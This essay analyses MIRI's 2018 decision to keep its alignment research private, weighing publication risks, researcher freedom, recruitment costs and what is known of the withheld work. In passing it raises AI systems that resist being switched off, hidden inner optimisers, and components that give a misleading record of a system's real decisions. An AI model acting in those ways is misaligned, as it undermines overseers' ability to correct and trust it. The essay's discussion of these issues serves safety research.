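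The answer weakens the case for secrecy in one respect. If nobody outside MIRI can do much with the notebooks, publishing them does little immediate harm as well as little good. The danger is that somebody at an AI company could see how to develop a half-finished idea before alignment researchers do, since far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. But Soares also complained that people who read MIRI's papers often deeply misunderstood why it had written them, which suggests that few readers could have taken the ideas further.

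Secrecy also postpones the hardest decision about whether to publish. MIRI would know more later, but it would still have to choose, because a theory becomes most useful for both alignment and capabilities when it is clear enough for other people to apply.

### An illustrative calculation

The effect of publishing depends heavily on the size of the harm and on how well MIRI can recognise it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that MIRI has 100 insights. Publishing each of 95 would do 1 unit of good, and publishing each of the other 5 would do 50 units of harm. The total is 95 − (5 × 50) = −155 if MIRI publishes everything and 0 if it publishes nothing.

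Now suppose that MIRI reviews each insight and stops 80% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. One harmful insight gets through, along with an average of 66.5 harmless ones, for a total of 66.5 − 50 = +16.5. The middle column of the table repeats the calculation with a harm of 10 for each harmful insight.

| Policy | Harm of 10 each | Harm of 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | +45 | −155 |
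| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Review each insight | +56.5 | +16.5 |

A few dangerous insights can therefore outweigh many good ones, even if 95% of the research is harmless. The review gives the best result in both columns despite its many mistakes. With these error rates, it beats both simpler policies whenever the harm is between about 7 and 66.5. MIRI should publish everything if the harm is smaller than that, and nothing if it is larger.

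The review only helps because it is better than chance. If MIRI had no idea which insights were dangerous, it would stop the same share of dangerous and safe ones. If it published 30% of everything at random, for example, the total would be −46.5 with a harm of 50 and +13.5 with a harm of 10. It would do better to publish nothing in the first case and everything in the second. So the claim that nobody can predict which insights are dangerous favours secrecy only if MIRI also believes that publishing an average insight would do more harm than good.

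MIRI's actual policy was a strict review, since it allowed a release when somebody could name a specific benefit to safety. It would block the release of many dangerous insights, but also of many of the 95 harmless ones, whose benefits may be small and hard to name in advance.

The result can also change if other people would soon find the same insights. Suppose they would find 80% of the dangerous ones, because so many researchers work on capabilities, but only 20% of the harmless ones. If MIRI's decision makes no difference to an insight that others would find anyway, publishing everything gives (0.8 × 95) − (0.2 × 250) = +26, even with a harm of 50. But if others were equally likely to find both kinds, the benefits and harms would shrink by the same proportion, so publishing everything would still be worse than publishing nothing.

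### Attackers, defenders and careless developers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people who want to misuse it or those who want to prevent misuse. They noted that AI researchers often borrowed their arguments from computer security, where experts usually favour disclosure. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more, because attackers might well have found it anyway and the software's maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically.

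Other kinds of knowledge mostly help attackers. For instance, a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research was often closer to this than to computer security. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can fix with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would make misuse worse on balance. They did not count the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, so they were not saying that researchers should withhold all of this work.

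Shevlane and Dafoe argued that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but unlikely to have made it themselves, a range they called a "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery, even very capable organisations fall in this zone. One example would be a large AI company that could apply MIRI's theory but would never have developed it. MIRI could not remove this risk by publishing the mathematics and withholding the code, because a company with good engineers could write its own.

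This work supports MIRI's general caution, but Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, while MIRI worried more about well-meaning developers building something they cannot control. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that their approach could also apply to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. They noted that the best defence may then be to fix the technology itself, and that researchers could delay publication until they have done so.

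In MIRI's case, the same company could be both the careless developer and the defender. A company that learns how to build a system that is easier to align might use the idea to make its next system safer, more powerful or both. Publication would do more good if the company cared about alignment and had time to work on it, and more harm if it was in a close race. This connects MIRI's argument to Bostrom's 2017 paper, since developers in a close race are less willing to accept the delays that safety might require.

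Bostrom also gave a reason to publish that applies particularly to safety research. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether their AI is powerful, but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside critics can correct this. He added that a group whose members are unusually altruistic and safety-minded might gain less from outsiders, who may care less about safety than the group does. But he warned that most groups will think of themselves this way, whether or not it is true.

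Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask what decision about publishing they would want their whole field to make. They rejected the common excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. For MIRI, the answer to their question depends on which field is meant. AGI would probably take longer to arrive if every capabilities researcher kept their results private, but if every alignment researcher did so, they would lose the chance to learn from each other and might not be ready when AGI arrived.

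### What if AGI is near?

Soares accepted that his argument would be weaker if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to producing AGI. MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities, and most of their value would come from helping to align the systems that other people were already building. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he did not want to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

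This was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it doesn't fit well with MIRI's history. By 2017 its leaders had come to expect AGI sooner, and to expect it to come from something like existing machine learning. Both changes should have made them less worried that MIRI's theoretical work would speed up capabilities, yet MIRI became more secretive. Expecting AGI sooner did strengthen its other reason for secrecy, which was that researchers would make faster progress in private.

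Another commenter on Bensinger's post asked how the policy fitted with the views of Paul Christiano, who thought that developers might build AGI without fundamental new insights into intelligence. The commenter suggested that someone who was unsure could support both sharing deep insights about intelligence cautiously and researching how to align systems based on existing methods. If Christiano was right, MIRI's insights would have been less dangerous to publish, because developers would not have needed them.

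Later events fit Christiano's view better. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, describes how developers came much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In hindsight, this makes it less likely that publishing a new theory in 2018 would have made much difference to their speed.

### Has alignment research sped up capabilities?

The same essay gives the best evidence that alignment research can speed up capabilities, but its examples from OpenAI are mostly engineering projects. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Christiano and others developed this technique partly to make AI safer. OpenAI then used it to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT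 with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was not trained this way. OpenAI later used the technique in ChatGPT, whose success brought billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano has disputed how much the technique mattered, arguing that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. The essay's author finds this hard to believe, given the InstructGPT result. If the author is right, a method of controlling AI also made AI easier to sell, as in the objection to the interval arithmetic analogy. But this case is a poor guide to the risks of MIRI's mathematics, because developers could test the technique on a real model and see immediately that it worked, while engineers couldn't use logical induction that way.

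The evidence about MIRI's own theory is mostly opinion. In the comments on an earlier essay in the same series, also titled *What just happened*, an early contributor to agent foundations wrote that the field had little connection to aligning the AI systems companies are now building. Another commenter thought that MIRI's attempt to solve alignment had not made the world significantly more dangerous. A third argued that if theoretical research produced the deep insights its supporters hoped for, it would also speed up capabilities. The essay's author agreed that this was an important gap in the case for such research, but still expected the research to help alignment more than capabilities.

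Soares's argument was about what would happen if MIRI's research succeeded, so it could still be right even if the theory MIRI published has had little effect on capabilities. But so small an effect would suggest that the danger was less likely than MIRI feared, because the theory had to become useful before it could be dangerous. The published work is also a biased sample of MIRI's research, since MIRI screened logical induction before releasing it.

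## Why did MIRI expect researchers to work better in private, and at what cost?

MIRI also expected privacy to speed up its research, whether or not any of its ideas turned out to be dangerous. In the 2018 announcement, Nate Soares wrote that MIRI was in a hurry and that he expected "a significant net speed-up" from the policy. He thought researchers would have more ideas if they were less afraid of the consequences, and would save time and attention by not having to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. He also thought outsiders would lose little, because the ideas were not yet in a form they could use.

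### Walls inside researchers' heads

MIRI's researchers knew that an alignment idea might also help someone build more powerful AI. Working out whether a particular idea could do this takes a lot of effort, and a researcher who has just had the idea has not yet done that work. Soares wrote that many of his colleagues therefore "flinch away" from having such ideas, which he described as having walls within their own heads. In his view, researchers who work in public implicitly limit themselves to ideas that are fine to share with everybody, and so give up a much larger number that are only probably safe, which might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

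Privacy lets researchers wait to check an idea for dangers until they know it works. For example, a researcher might have 20 ideas, need an hour to find out that 18 don't work, and need a day to check each idea for dangers. Checking every idea before mentioning it to a colleague would take 20 days, while checking only the two that survive would take two. These numbers are invented, but Soares reported that MIRI had benefited from delaying the check, even when the fears later seemed "paranoid or silly".

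Soares's evidence was that researchers, including him, reported thinking more freely and brainstorming further in the closed rooms and on retreats. These reports are some evidence, because only the researcher can notice a thought they avoided. But Soares did not say how many people made them, or whether anyone had noticed no difference. People may also feel freer on a retreat because they are away from email and among close colleagues, and they can feel freer without having better ideas. MIRI could have asked researchers to rate ideas from closed and ordinary sessions a year later, without telling them which session each idea came from, but Soares described no such comparison.

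MIRI had also helped to create the fear. Soares wrote that it tried to encourage a conservative "security mindset", which treats many ideas near alignment as possibly useful for capabilities until someone shows that they are harmless. Giving researchers a private place to think made sense if that caution was justified, but if it was exaggerated, MIRI could have given them much of the same freedom, with fewer drawbacks, by telling them to worry less.

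Ben Pace, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong, found this argument more surprising than the others. In the comments on Bensinger's post linking to the announcement, he asked whether it matched other people's experience. David Manheim replied that it did, because biosecurity has a similar problem. People in that field avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the biological threats they worry about, since this could prompt bad actors to look into them. Manheim thought the two issues were different, but said that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

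Manheim's wall separates thinking from conversation, which makes it slightly different from the one Soares wanted to remove. MIRI's policy could make Manheim's wall higher, because staff who think more freely in private will know more things that they cannot tell friends in other research groups.

A later MIRI team ran into this difficulty. Thomas Kwa, who worked on it from September 2022 to September 2023, described it in a dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Soares loosely mentored the team. By Kwa's account, members could share their own ideas as they saw fit but needed Soares's approval to share ideas that came from him. The project aimed to have them absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea they had might derive from one of his. They would have needed a long conversation about where each insight had come from before sharing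 anything, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares remembered a looser arrangement, in which the team's obligation was to follow the judgement of one of its members, Vivek Hebbar. He thought he had perhaps not made this clear to the others.

### Time and attention

Soares also argued that an audience distracts researchers. He wrote that scientists have often done early work alone or in isolated places, perhaps because this lets them slowly develop a new way to divide up a subject. A scientist with an audience has to keep translating new ideas into language other people already use. He thought researchers would find it hard to appreciate how much attention they spend on how their work will look until they had spent a long time in a closed room. He compared this to start-ups, whose founders often say they focus better in "stealth mode", before they tell the public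 what they are making.

Academic papers were a particular burden. A typical MIRI result was that its researchers had become a little less confused about something. Soares knew of no venue in AI that would publish such a result on its own, partly because the new understanding usually sounds obvious once someone states it. He apologised that his own academic papers did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about.

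Even so, Soares did not consider focus, on its own, a major reason for the policy. Pace gave it more weight. In another comment, he quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and believed this had given him lasting confidence in his ability. Grothendieck later met mathematicians who seemed more brilliant than him, but he thought they had remained within limits that others had set for them. Pace concluded that MIRI's decision was "quite sensible".

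Examples like this are weak evidence, because people remember the isolated researchers who succeeded and rarely hear of those who spent years on a mistake. Isolated researchers can also repeat existing work. Henri Lebesgue had published much of what Grothendieck worked out alone about measuring length and volume in 1902. Grothendieck did his most famous work later, while running a seminar with many colleagues and students. The comparison with start-ups has a different weakness. A start-up usually leaves stealth mode to sell something and then finds out whether customers want it, whereas MIRI had no launch date and nothing to sell.

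Writing for other people can also be part of the research. Soares mentioned that the researchers became less confused while writing "Logical Induction". A colleague who shares a researcher's intuitions may not notice a gap in an argument, but the researcher often has to fill that gap to explain the argument to a stranger. MIRI's staff could still write careful papers for each other, but then privacy would save them less time.

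Researchers can also avoid much of the distraction without keeping anything secret. MIRI had recently encouraged its staff to worry less about a wide audience, even in public work, and to treat clear explanation as a secondary priority. A researcher could follow this advice by posting rough notes and ignoring the replies. Soares would probably have answered that knowing strangers will read the notes is itself distracting, which is plausible but hard to measure.

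### Faraday's notebooks

Soares thought other researchers could wait until MIRI had simplified its ideas, just as most scientists could skip Faraday's notebooks and wait for Maxwell's equations. He wrote that he would have felt worse about withholding the research if the rest of the world had shared MIRI's confusions and worried about them as much. But he said most people in the field looked at MIRI's staff "kind of funny" when they got excited about something like logical induction.

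The history of electromagnetism supports his point about most readers, but not about Maxwell. *Maxwell on Faraday* (2009), a post on a physics blog, quotes the preface in which Maxwell recalled deciding to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read Faraday. Maxwell could do so because Faraday had been publishing his experiments and ideas since the 1830s, without waiting for someone to put them into equations. Maxwell's 1865 version had twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside likewise used Maxwell's published work to reduce them to the familiar four.

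Soares gave other examples of this kind of simplification. Lagrange and Hamilton reformulated Newton's mechanics, and Cauchy put calculus on firmer foundations. All three also improved on work that their predecessors had made public. Early publication may therefore be very valuable to one or two readers, whom the author could not have picked out in advance, even if it is useless to nearly everyone else. If MIRI kept its early work private, it would have to hire the person who could simplify it.

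Donald Hobson, commenting on Bensinger's post, thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A talented student who might join MIRI in five years was probably already reading its work, partly to find out whether they could do it. By the time they joined, they would have been thinking along the right lines for years. Hobson agreed that MIRI should not broadcast its discussions live, but he suggested that it post material once it understood the area well enough to be confident that the material was safe. If formal papers took too long, he thought dedicated readers would still read "any rough scraps".

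This is a good answer to Soares's argument, because it holds even if MIRI's ideas are not useful to the average machine learning researcher. Rough notes might confuse readers more than MIRI's papers did, but a student has years to ask questions and correct mistakes.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed the costs of the policy in the announcement and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, since it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
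- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and make some relationships more awkward.

Nate Soares planned to work hard on reducing the policy's harm to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks more or less in full, and he regretted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems.

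These costs had stopped MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier for most of its research. Soares explained that outreach and funding had since become less pressing. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico that many leading AI researchers attended. Before then, MIRI had been one of the few groups trying to persuade scientists to take the problem seriously, and it needed public work to show them. By 2018, Soares believed that most activity motivated by concern about AGI was outreach or field-building. There were also three other dedicated technical teams, at OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI thought it could contribute more by working directly on research. It had also raised far more money in 2017 than in 2016, although Soares still called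 funding something of a bottleneck.

These changes did little to help recruitment, which had become more important. Soares wrote that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new research, whereas the older work had needed a rather unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI was therefore trying to hire more people just as it stopped showing candidates what they would work on. Soares suggested that candidates judge by the older research, since anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either.

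MIRI tried to make up for this by meeting candidates in person. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, and in the summer of 2018 it took on six interns and 30 fellows. In a November 2019 question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris said that he spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach. He did most of the technical interviews for engineers, taught at the workshops and managed a programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months. He also warned readers that there were many questions about his technical research that he could not answer because it was not public. MIRI would have needed someone to do much of this recruitment anyway, so secrecy accounts for only part of the time Shlegeris spent on it.

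The effort of keeping secrets is easy to underestimate. Pace, who had defended MIRI's policy, described it in a December 2019 review of *On the Chatham House Rule*, an essay by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant. (The rule lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it.) Pace wrote that he now often began conversations with 5 to 25 minutes on what each person could repeat, and regularly turned down information that came with strict conditions. He had once seen a researcher discuss secrecy with one of Pace's friends for ten minutes before realising that, because of secrecy, the researcher could not give their reasons.

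Kwa's experience shows how a lack of outside criticism can waste time. When his team finally talked to Shlegeris, who by then worked elsewhere, Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa said he thought the team had been too cautious about sharing its work. But he also blamed its disappointing results on inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and the difficulty of communicating with Soares. The team began nearly four years after the announcement and worked on a different project, so its problems do not show how much secrecy had slowed MIRI's earlier research.

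### Field-building and duplicated work

Pace supported the policy, but in the comments on Bensinger's post he called it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. He thought the policy made sense because MIRI had decided to focus entirely on research for at least the next few years.

This treats research and field-building as separate activities, but Hobson's student learns the subject by reading research. If MIRI stops publishing, other groups can still persuade people that alignment matters, but they cannot teach what MIRI has discovered. They may also recruit people into research that MIRI already believes is hopeless, for reasons it cannot share.

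Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, was the commenter who worried about duplicating MIRI's work in a dissertation. MIRI could read whatever he published and avoid repeating it, but he could not read MIRI's private results or tell whether MIRI had solved the problem he was working on, tried and failed, or never looked at it. A failed attempt might have been especially useful to him, and in many cases it would have been safer to share than a success.

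Some duplication can be valuable. Another commenter, John_Maxwell, mentioned a NASA practice of having three independent teams write the same software, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. He thought a similar argument could justify several independent alignment teams. If each of three teams has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Researchers who read each other's work from the start may pick up the same wrong assumptions, so a period of separation could help. But the teams eventually have to compare their answers. NASA can do this because it has all three programs. For Turner and MIRI to do it, MIRI would have had to show him its results at some point.

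### Would a private review have been enough?

MIRI could probably have kept most of the benefits of privacy with a less secretive rule. To stop researchers from fearing their own ideas, it had to promise that nobody would release an idea before the people involved had thought about the dangers. It did not have to keep the idea private by default afterwards. For example, each team could have reviewed its results every six months and posted rough notes on everything that no member objected to sharing. With that veto, nobody would have needed to censor themselves during the research. The main difference from MIRI's policy is that release would have been the default.

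If ten researchers had each spent two days on each of two reviews a year, the reviews would have taken 40 working days a year, or a little under 2% of their time. Some of this work would have been useful to MIRI anyway, because new staff could have read the notes. Setting a fixed date would also have helped, since researchers who treat explanation as a secondary priority have little reason to start a review themselves.

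Soares could have objected that an idea's dangers may take five or ten years to appear, so a review after six months might miss them. A researcher who believed this might continue to hold back. The objection is reasonable for a team's most promising ideas, which it could keep private for longer. It is less convincing for failed experiments, reading lists, descriptions of open problems and reasons for abandoning an approach, which would have been among the most useful things for Turner and Hobson's student. Clear rules can also make conversation easier, as Conjecture, an AI safety company, later argued in its own secrecy policy.

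Kwa suggested almost the opposite order. He thought his team was unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once, so it could have worked in public until it began to get impressive results, then gone private. The team would have received criticism early, when it could most easily have changed direction. But researchers would have had to work in public at the stage when Soares thought they most needed privacy. They would also have had to notice in time that their results were becoming dangerous. Kwa's approach suits an inexperienced team that is stuck and needs advice. A regular review is closer to what Soares wanted, because researchers could have thought in private first and outsiders would still have had something to criticise within a year.

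## What is known about the research MIRI kept private?

MIRI withheld the technical details of the software-heavy lines of research it began in 2017. Outsiders know about them mainly from a short description in the November 2018 announcement, job advertisements, fundraising appeals, and remarks by staff and job applicants. These sources give the aims of the research, its main programming language, and the names of many people MIRI hired, but they don't describe any algorithms or experiments.

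### Where the ideas came from

Nate Soares traced the new directions to ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had each developed separately. Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda with Soares, began a predecessor of the work in about 2015, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would prove fruitful. At least one direction also drew heavily on approaches Soares had been considering that year. He did not say who had which idea, so outsiders cannot tell, for instance, who first proposed looking for an alternative to gradient descent.

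MIRI seems to have kept the projects private from about the time they began. In his November 2019 question-and-answer session, Buck Shlegeris quoted his colleague Rob Bensinger, who dated MIRI's announcement of nondisclosure to April 2017. That was a year and a half before the post that set out the policy, and it fits Soares's recollection that MIRI made the switch while Jessica Taylor still worked there.

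Soares saw the new work as a continuation of agent foundations research with different methods. Researchers would build software to test their intuitions, along with tools that let them revise it and try again quickly. They were not trying to make existing AI systems more reliable, because MIRI thought that even with major progress on reliability, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

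Soares described three themes, the first in several sentences and the other two in one sentence each. His wording implies some tests for success, but he did not publish any.

### New foundations for optimisation

MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent with "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that were transparent and easy to align from the start. Soares required the replacement to be useful for about as wide a range of problems as existing machine learning, and to produce systems that were much easier to align. It did not have to be as fast or as convenient.

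These requirements are very hard to meet together. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order is transparent, but it can only sort. To succeed, MIRI would have needed a method that could learn many different tasks without a programmer designing a new solution for each one. Engineers would also have had to be able to tell what goal the resulting system was pursuing, even after it became highly capable. Soares did not think MIRI was close to this. He wrote that its algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats "anytime soon", and that many ways of attempting the project were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", though he believed MIRI's approach had a chance.

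Soares also told recruits that the research might answer, for example, whether anyone can set a limit, without loopholes, on how much optimisation goes on inside an optimiser. In an invented example of a possible loophole, a program tries 1,024 random candidates and keeps the best. One simple measure of its optimisation is how many times you must halve 1,024 to get down to one, which is ten. If the candidates are themselves programs, the winner could run its own search through a billion options, which is about thirty halvings. Limiting the program to 1,024 candidates would limit the outer search to ten halvings but would not limit the inner search.

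Soares feared that gradient descent might produce an inner search like this. A reliable upper bound would let engineers rule out a powerful hidden search even if they could not read the whole system. The bound would also have to cover searches the system passed to another computer.

John_Maxwell, a commenter on Bensinger's post about the announcement, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" for two different activities. Machine learning researchers normally use the word to mean finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two have little in common and that the algorithms for them are often quite different. He was right that the word is ambiguous, but MIRI's worry was that mathematical optimization could produce an agent that does the other kind. A good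 theory would need to distinguish the two and explain when one leads to the other.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that any replacement for neural networks could avoid their complexity. He pointed out that a neural network is just a very flexible formula that gradient descent adjusts. Recognising a cat or judging a position in Go is complicated, so he expected any model that could do it to be complicated too, whatever kind of formula it used.

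Steiner's argument is convincing if MIRI needed its systems to be simple, but a complicated system can still be understandable if people can study it one part at a time. An engineer can find the part of a million-line accounting program that calculates sales tax, for example. Steiner himself suggested something similar, a model made of reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, with relatively few connections between them. But he also gave a reason to doubt that it would work well. He thought residual networks, a successful type of neural network, did well precisely because their designers stopped pretending that each artificial neuron stood for one human-sized idea. MIRI could accept a somewhat slower system in return for a clearer structure, but not one that could not do most of the tasks that neural networks can do.

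### Thinking that engineers can read

MIRI's second theme was to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". An engineer can already inspect a neural network's arithmetic, but may be unable to tell where a network that plans delivery routes represents the fact that a bridge is closed, or whether it uses that fact at all.

Older AI programs, known as "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, were readable because programmers wrote their facts and rules in explicit symbols. A route planner, for example, might contain the statement "the bridge is closed". But people had to write those rules, and nobody knows how to write a complete set for recognising a bridge in a photograph. Neural networks handle such tasks through "subsymbolic" processing, in which a single number usually has no meaning that a person could name. Soares wanted parts that people could read, but that were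 neither GOFAI nor completely cut off from subsymbolic processing.

He mentioned only parts of cognition, so MIRI could have made progress without explaining a whole mind. A reasonable test would be whether an engineer could read a component's beliefs or plans and use them to predict its behaviour in a new situation. The larger system would also need to rely on that component for important work. If MIRI had attached a readable planner to an opaque network, the network might have made the real decisions while the planner produced a misleading record of them.

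### Experiments on deeper problems

Soares's third theme was experimenting with "specific alignment problems" deeper than any that researchers had previously put into a computer environment. He did not name the problems. By 2018, other researchers had tested simple ones in toy games, such as whether a program would learn to stop people from switching it off. MIRI may have wanted to run similar tests on the questions in its 2014 agenda. For example, it could have written a small program that designs its own replacement and tested whether the replacement kept the same goal. No public source confirms this guess, which is based on MIRI's earlier interests.

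Such an experiment would succeed only if the software preserved what made the original problem hard, which is that the designer cannot predict what its replacement will do. If the replacement were no more intelligent than the program that designed it, the designer could check everything it would do. Researchers would also have to learn something from the experiment that they could not have worked out on paper and that applied to much more capable systems.

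Across all three themes, Soares judged results by how much they reduced his confusion. He acknowledged that the evidence for this was mostly abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. He guessed that most outsiders would find the research only academically interesting, but he thought it might eventually lead to ways to address every basic problem in aligning an AGI that carries out limited tasks.

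### Why MIRI used Haskell

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with computer scientists who like mathematics, and often thought about the code in terms of type theory. Haskell is a "functional" language, meaning that its programs consist mainly of functions in the mathematical sense, which always give the same output for the same input.

A type is a label for the kind of value a piece of code can produce, such as a number, some text, or a function that turns text into a number. A type checker is a program that reads code before it runs and rejects it if the types do not fit together, as when the programmer tries to multiply a number by a word. A type checker rules out this kind of mistake for every possible input, while testing can miss a mistake that appears only with an input nobody tried.

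The following line is an illustration and not MIRI's code. Suppose a program compares possible plans by giving each one a score. In Haskell, the programmer could declare the scoring function like this:

`score :: Plan -> Int`

This means that `score` takes a plan and returns a whole number, and that it cannot affect the outside world. If it sent an email or deleted a file while scoring a plan, it would need the type `Plan -> IO Int`, where `IO` stands for input and output, and the checker would reject the original declaration. (Haskell has some "unsafe" functions that get around this rule, but a team can ban them.) The programmer therefore knows, without reading the rest of the function, that scoring a plan will not carry it out.

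But the checker cannot verify that the scores are sensible. A function that gives the highest score to the most harmful plan passes, because it also turns a plan into a whole number. The checker also does not guarantee that the function will finish.

In its December 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) wrote that a significant part of its work was in Haskell and benefited from experience with dependent types. These types, which some languages allow, can mention particular values, such as "a list of exactly five numbers" rather than just "a list of numbers". If a function joins a list of length *m* to one of length *n*, its type can require the result to have length *m* + *n*, and the type checker will then reject a version that drops an item. With enough effort, programmers can express many mathematical statements as types, and a program with the right type then serves as a proof of the statement.

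A job applicant's experience suggests the same thing. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur described applying to MIRI in 2019 with a background in logic and the theory of computation. After an online quiz, he had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, who asked him, among other things, about Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs that uses dependent types. MIRI then paid him to spend 14 hours on a programming task. Arthur chose not to share most of the questions, and he still did not know what he would work on if MIRI hired him. The researcher may have asked about Coq because of MIRI's research, or because of Arthur's background in logic.

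Type theory probably appealed to MIRI because types let people understand a large program by knowing what each part can and cannot do. When it announced that the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett had joined its staff, MIRI (2018) predicted that the main obstacle for future engineers would be that the building blocks of AI are not transparent enough.

However, a type checker can enforce a property only if somebody has defined it. Nobody knows how to write "this system pursues what its users want" as a type, and working out what that means is much of the alignment problem. Programmers can also learn little about a neural network from its type. An image classifier might have the type of a function from pictures to lists of probabilities, but it would have the same type before training, when its answers are random. Haskell would have been much more useful to MIRI if the researchers had first found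 an alternative to neural networks, one whose parts had meaningful types. Even without one, trying to write exact definitions may have helped them notice where they were still confused.

### The missing paper on tiling agents

The most specific result Soares announced was his solution to the original tiling agents problem, which he found while working mainly on the new directions. According to LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" when it creates further agents like itself. The problem is how the original agent can trust them to keep a similar goal.

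Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It is not intelligent enough to predict the successor's actions, so it cannot check them one by one. Instead, it would like to reason that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when it has a proof of safety.

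This reasoning assumes that anything the axioms prove is true. The agent cannot generally assume this about its own axioms because of Löb's theorem. By that theorem, if axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", they already prove *S*. An agent that trusted all proofs from its own axioms would accept "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and could therefore prove that 0 = 1. The agent could give its successor weaker axioms and trust those, but the successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

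Since Löb's theorem is true, a solution has to change something else, such as what the agent must prove before it acts. Soares did not explain what he had changed. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) explored one possibility, in which the agent proves that future safety proofs will exist instead of trying to prove safety directly. James Payor joined MIRI's research team in 2018, but he did not attribute the idea to Soares. He noted that somebody had suggested it online 13 years earlier and asked readers to point him to other work on the subject.

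Soares's tiling paper does not seem to have appeared. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2018, MIRI (2018) called it "forthcoming" and ranked it, along with a paper on inner alignment by Hubinger and four colleagues, above its other recent agent foundations results. The inner alignment paper came out in 2019 and came first on MIRI's list of major publications for that year, which did not include the tiling paper. The Soares posts that LessWrong lists under tiling date from 2013 and 2015. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) was still looking for people to help prove new tiling theorems. Those theorems were about a particular family of decision theories, so this does not show that Soares's solution was wrong.

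MIRI had planned to publish the paper, so the nondisclosure policy does not explain its absence. The simplest explanation is that Soares never found time to write it, as his remark about not putting much time into papers suggests. He may instead have found a mistake or lost interest. Without the paper, readers cannot check his claim to have solved the problem.

### The search for engineers

Soares hoped to hire people as able as a very good Google programmer. They did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience, but they had to move to Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting. Payor fitted this description. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced that he had joined after three years at a software start-up and had won a silver medal in an international programming competition for school students.

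In November 2018, Shlegeris predicted that MIRI would hire about ten engineers over the next year. When asked about this in the 2019 session, he said that it had hired around five, partly because he had come to think that MIRI needed to be more selective about technical ability. He suggested that engineers who liked functional programming could take a job using Haskell and gamble on MIRI wanting them once they were very good at it. He thought that a year in such a job would have made him about 15% more effective in his own research.

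In the two years to December 2019, MIRI added eight research staff, and it expected a ninth in February 2020. The ninth would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. MIRI planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

Fewer than 20 people worked on the private directions, but MIRI did not publish the exact number. The research team also included Hubinger, whose research was public by default, and people who worked on agent foundations, such as Demski. The backgrounds of the other recent recruits give few clues about the private research. Jeremy Schlatter had contributed to OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2, Seraphina Nix had studied mathematics and worked on deep reinforcement learning, and Rafe Kennedy had a degree in physics and philosophy and had worked at a data science start-up. MIRI did not say which projects they would join.

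### Edward Kmett's public work

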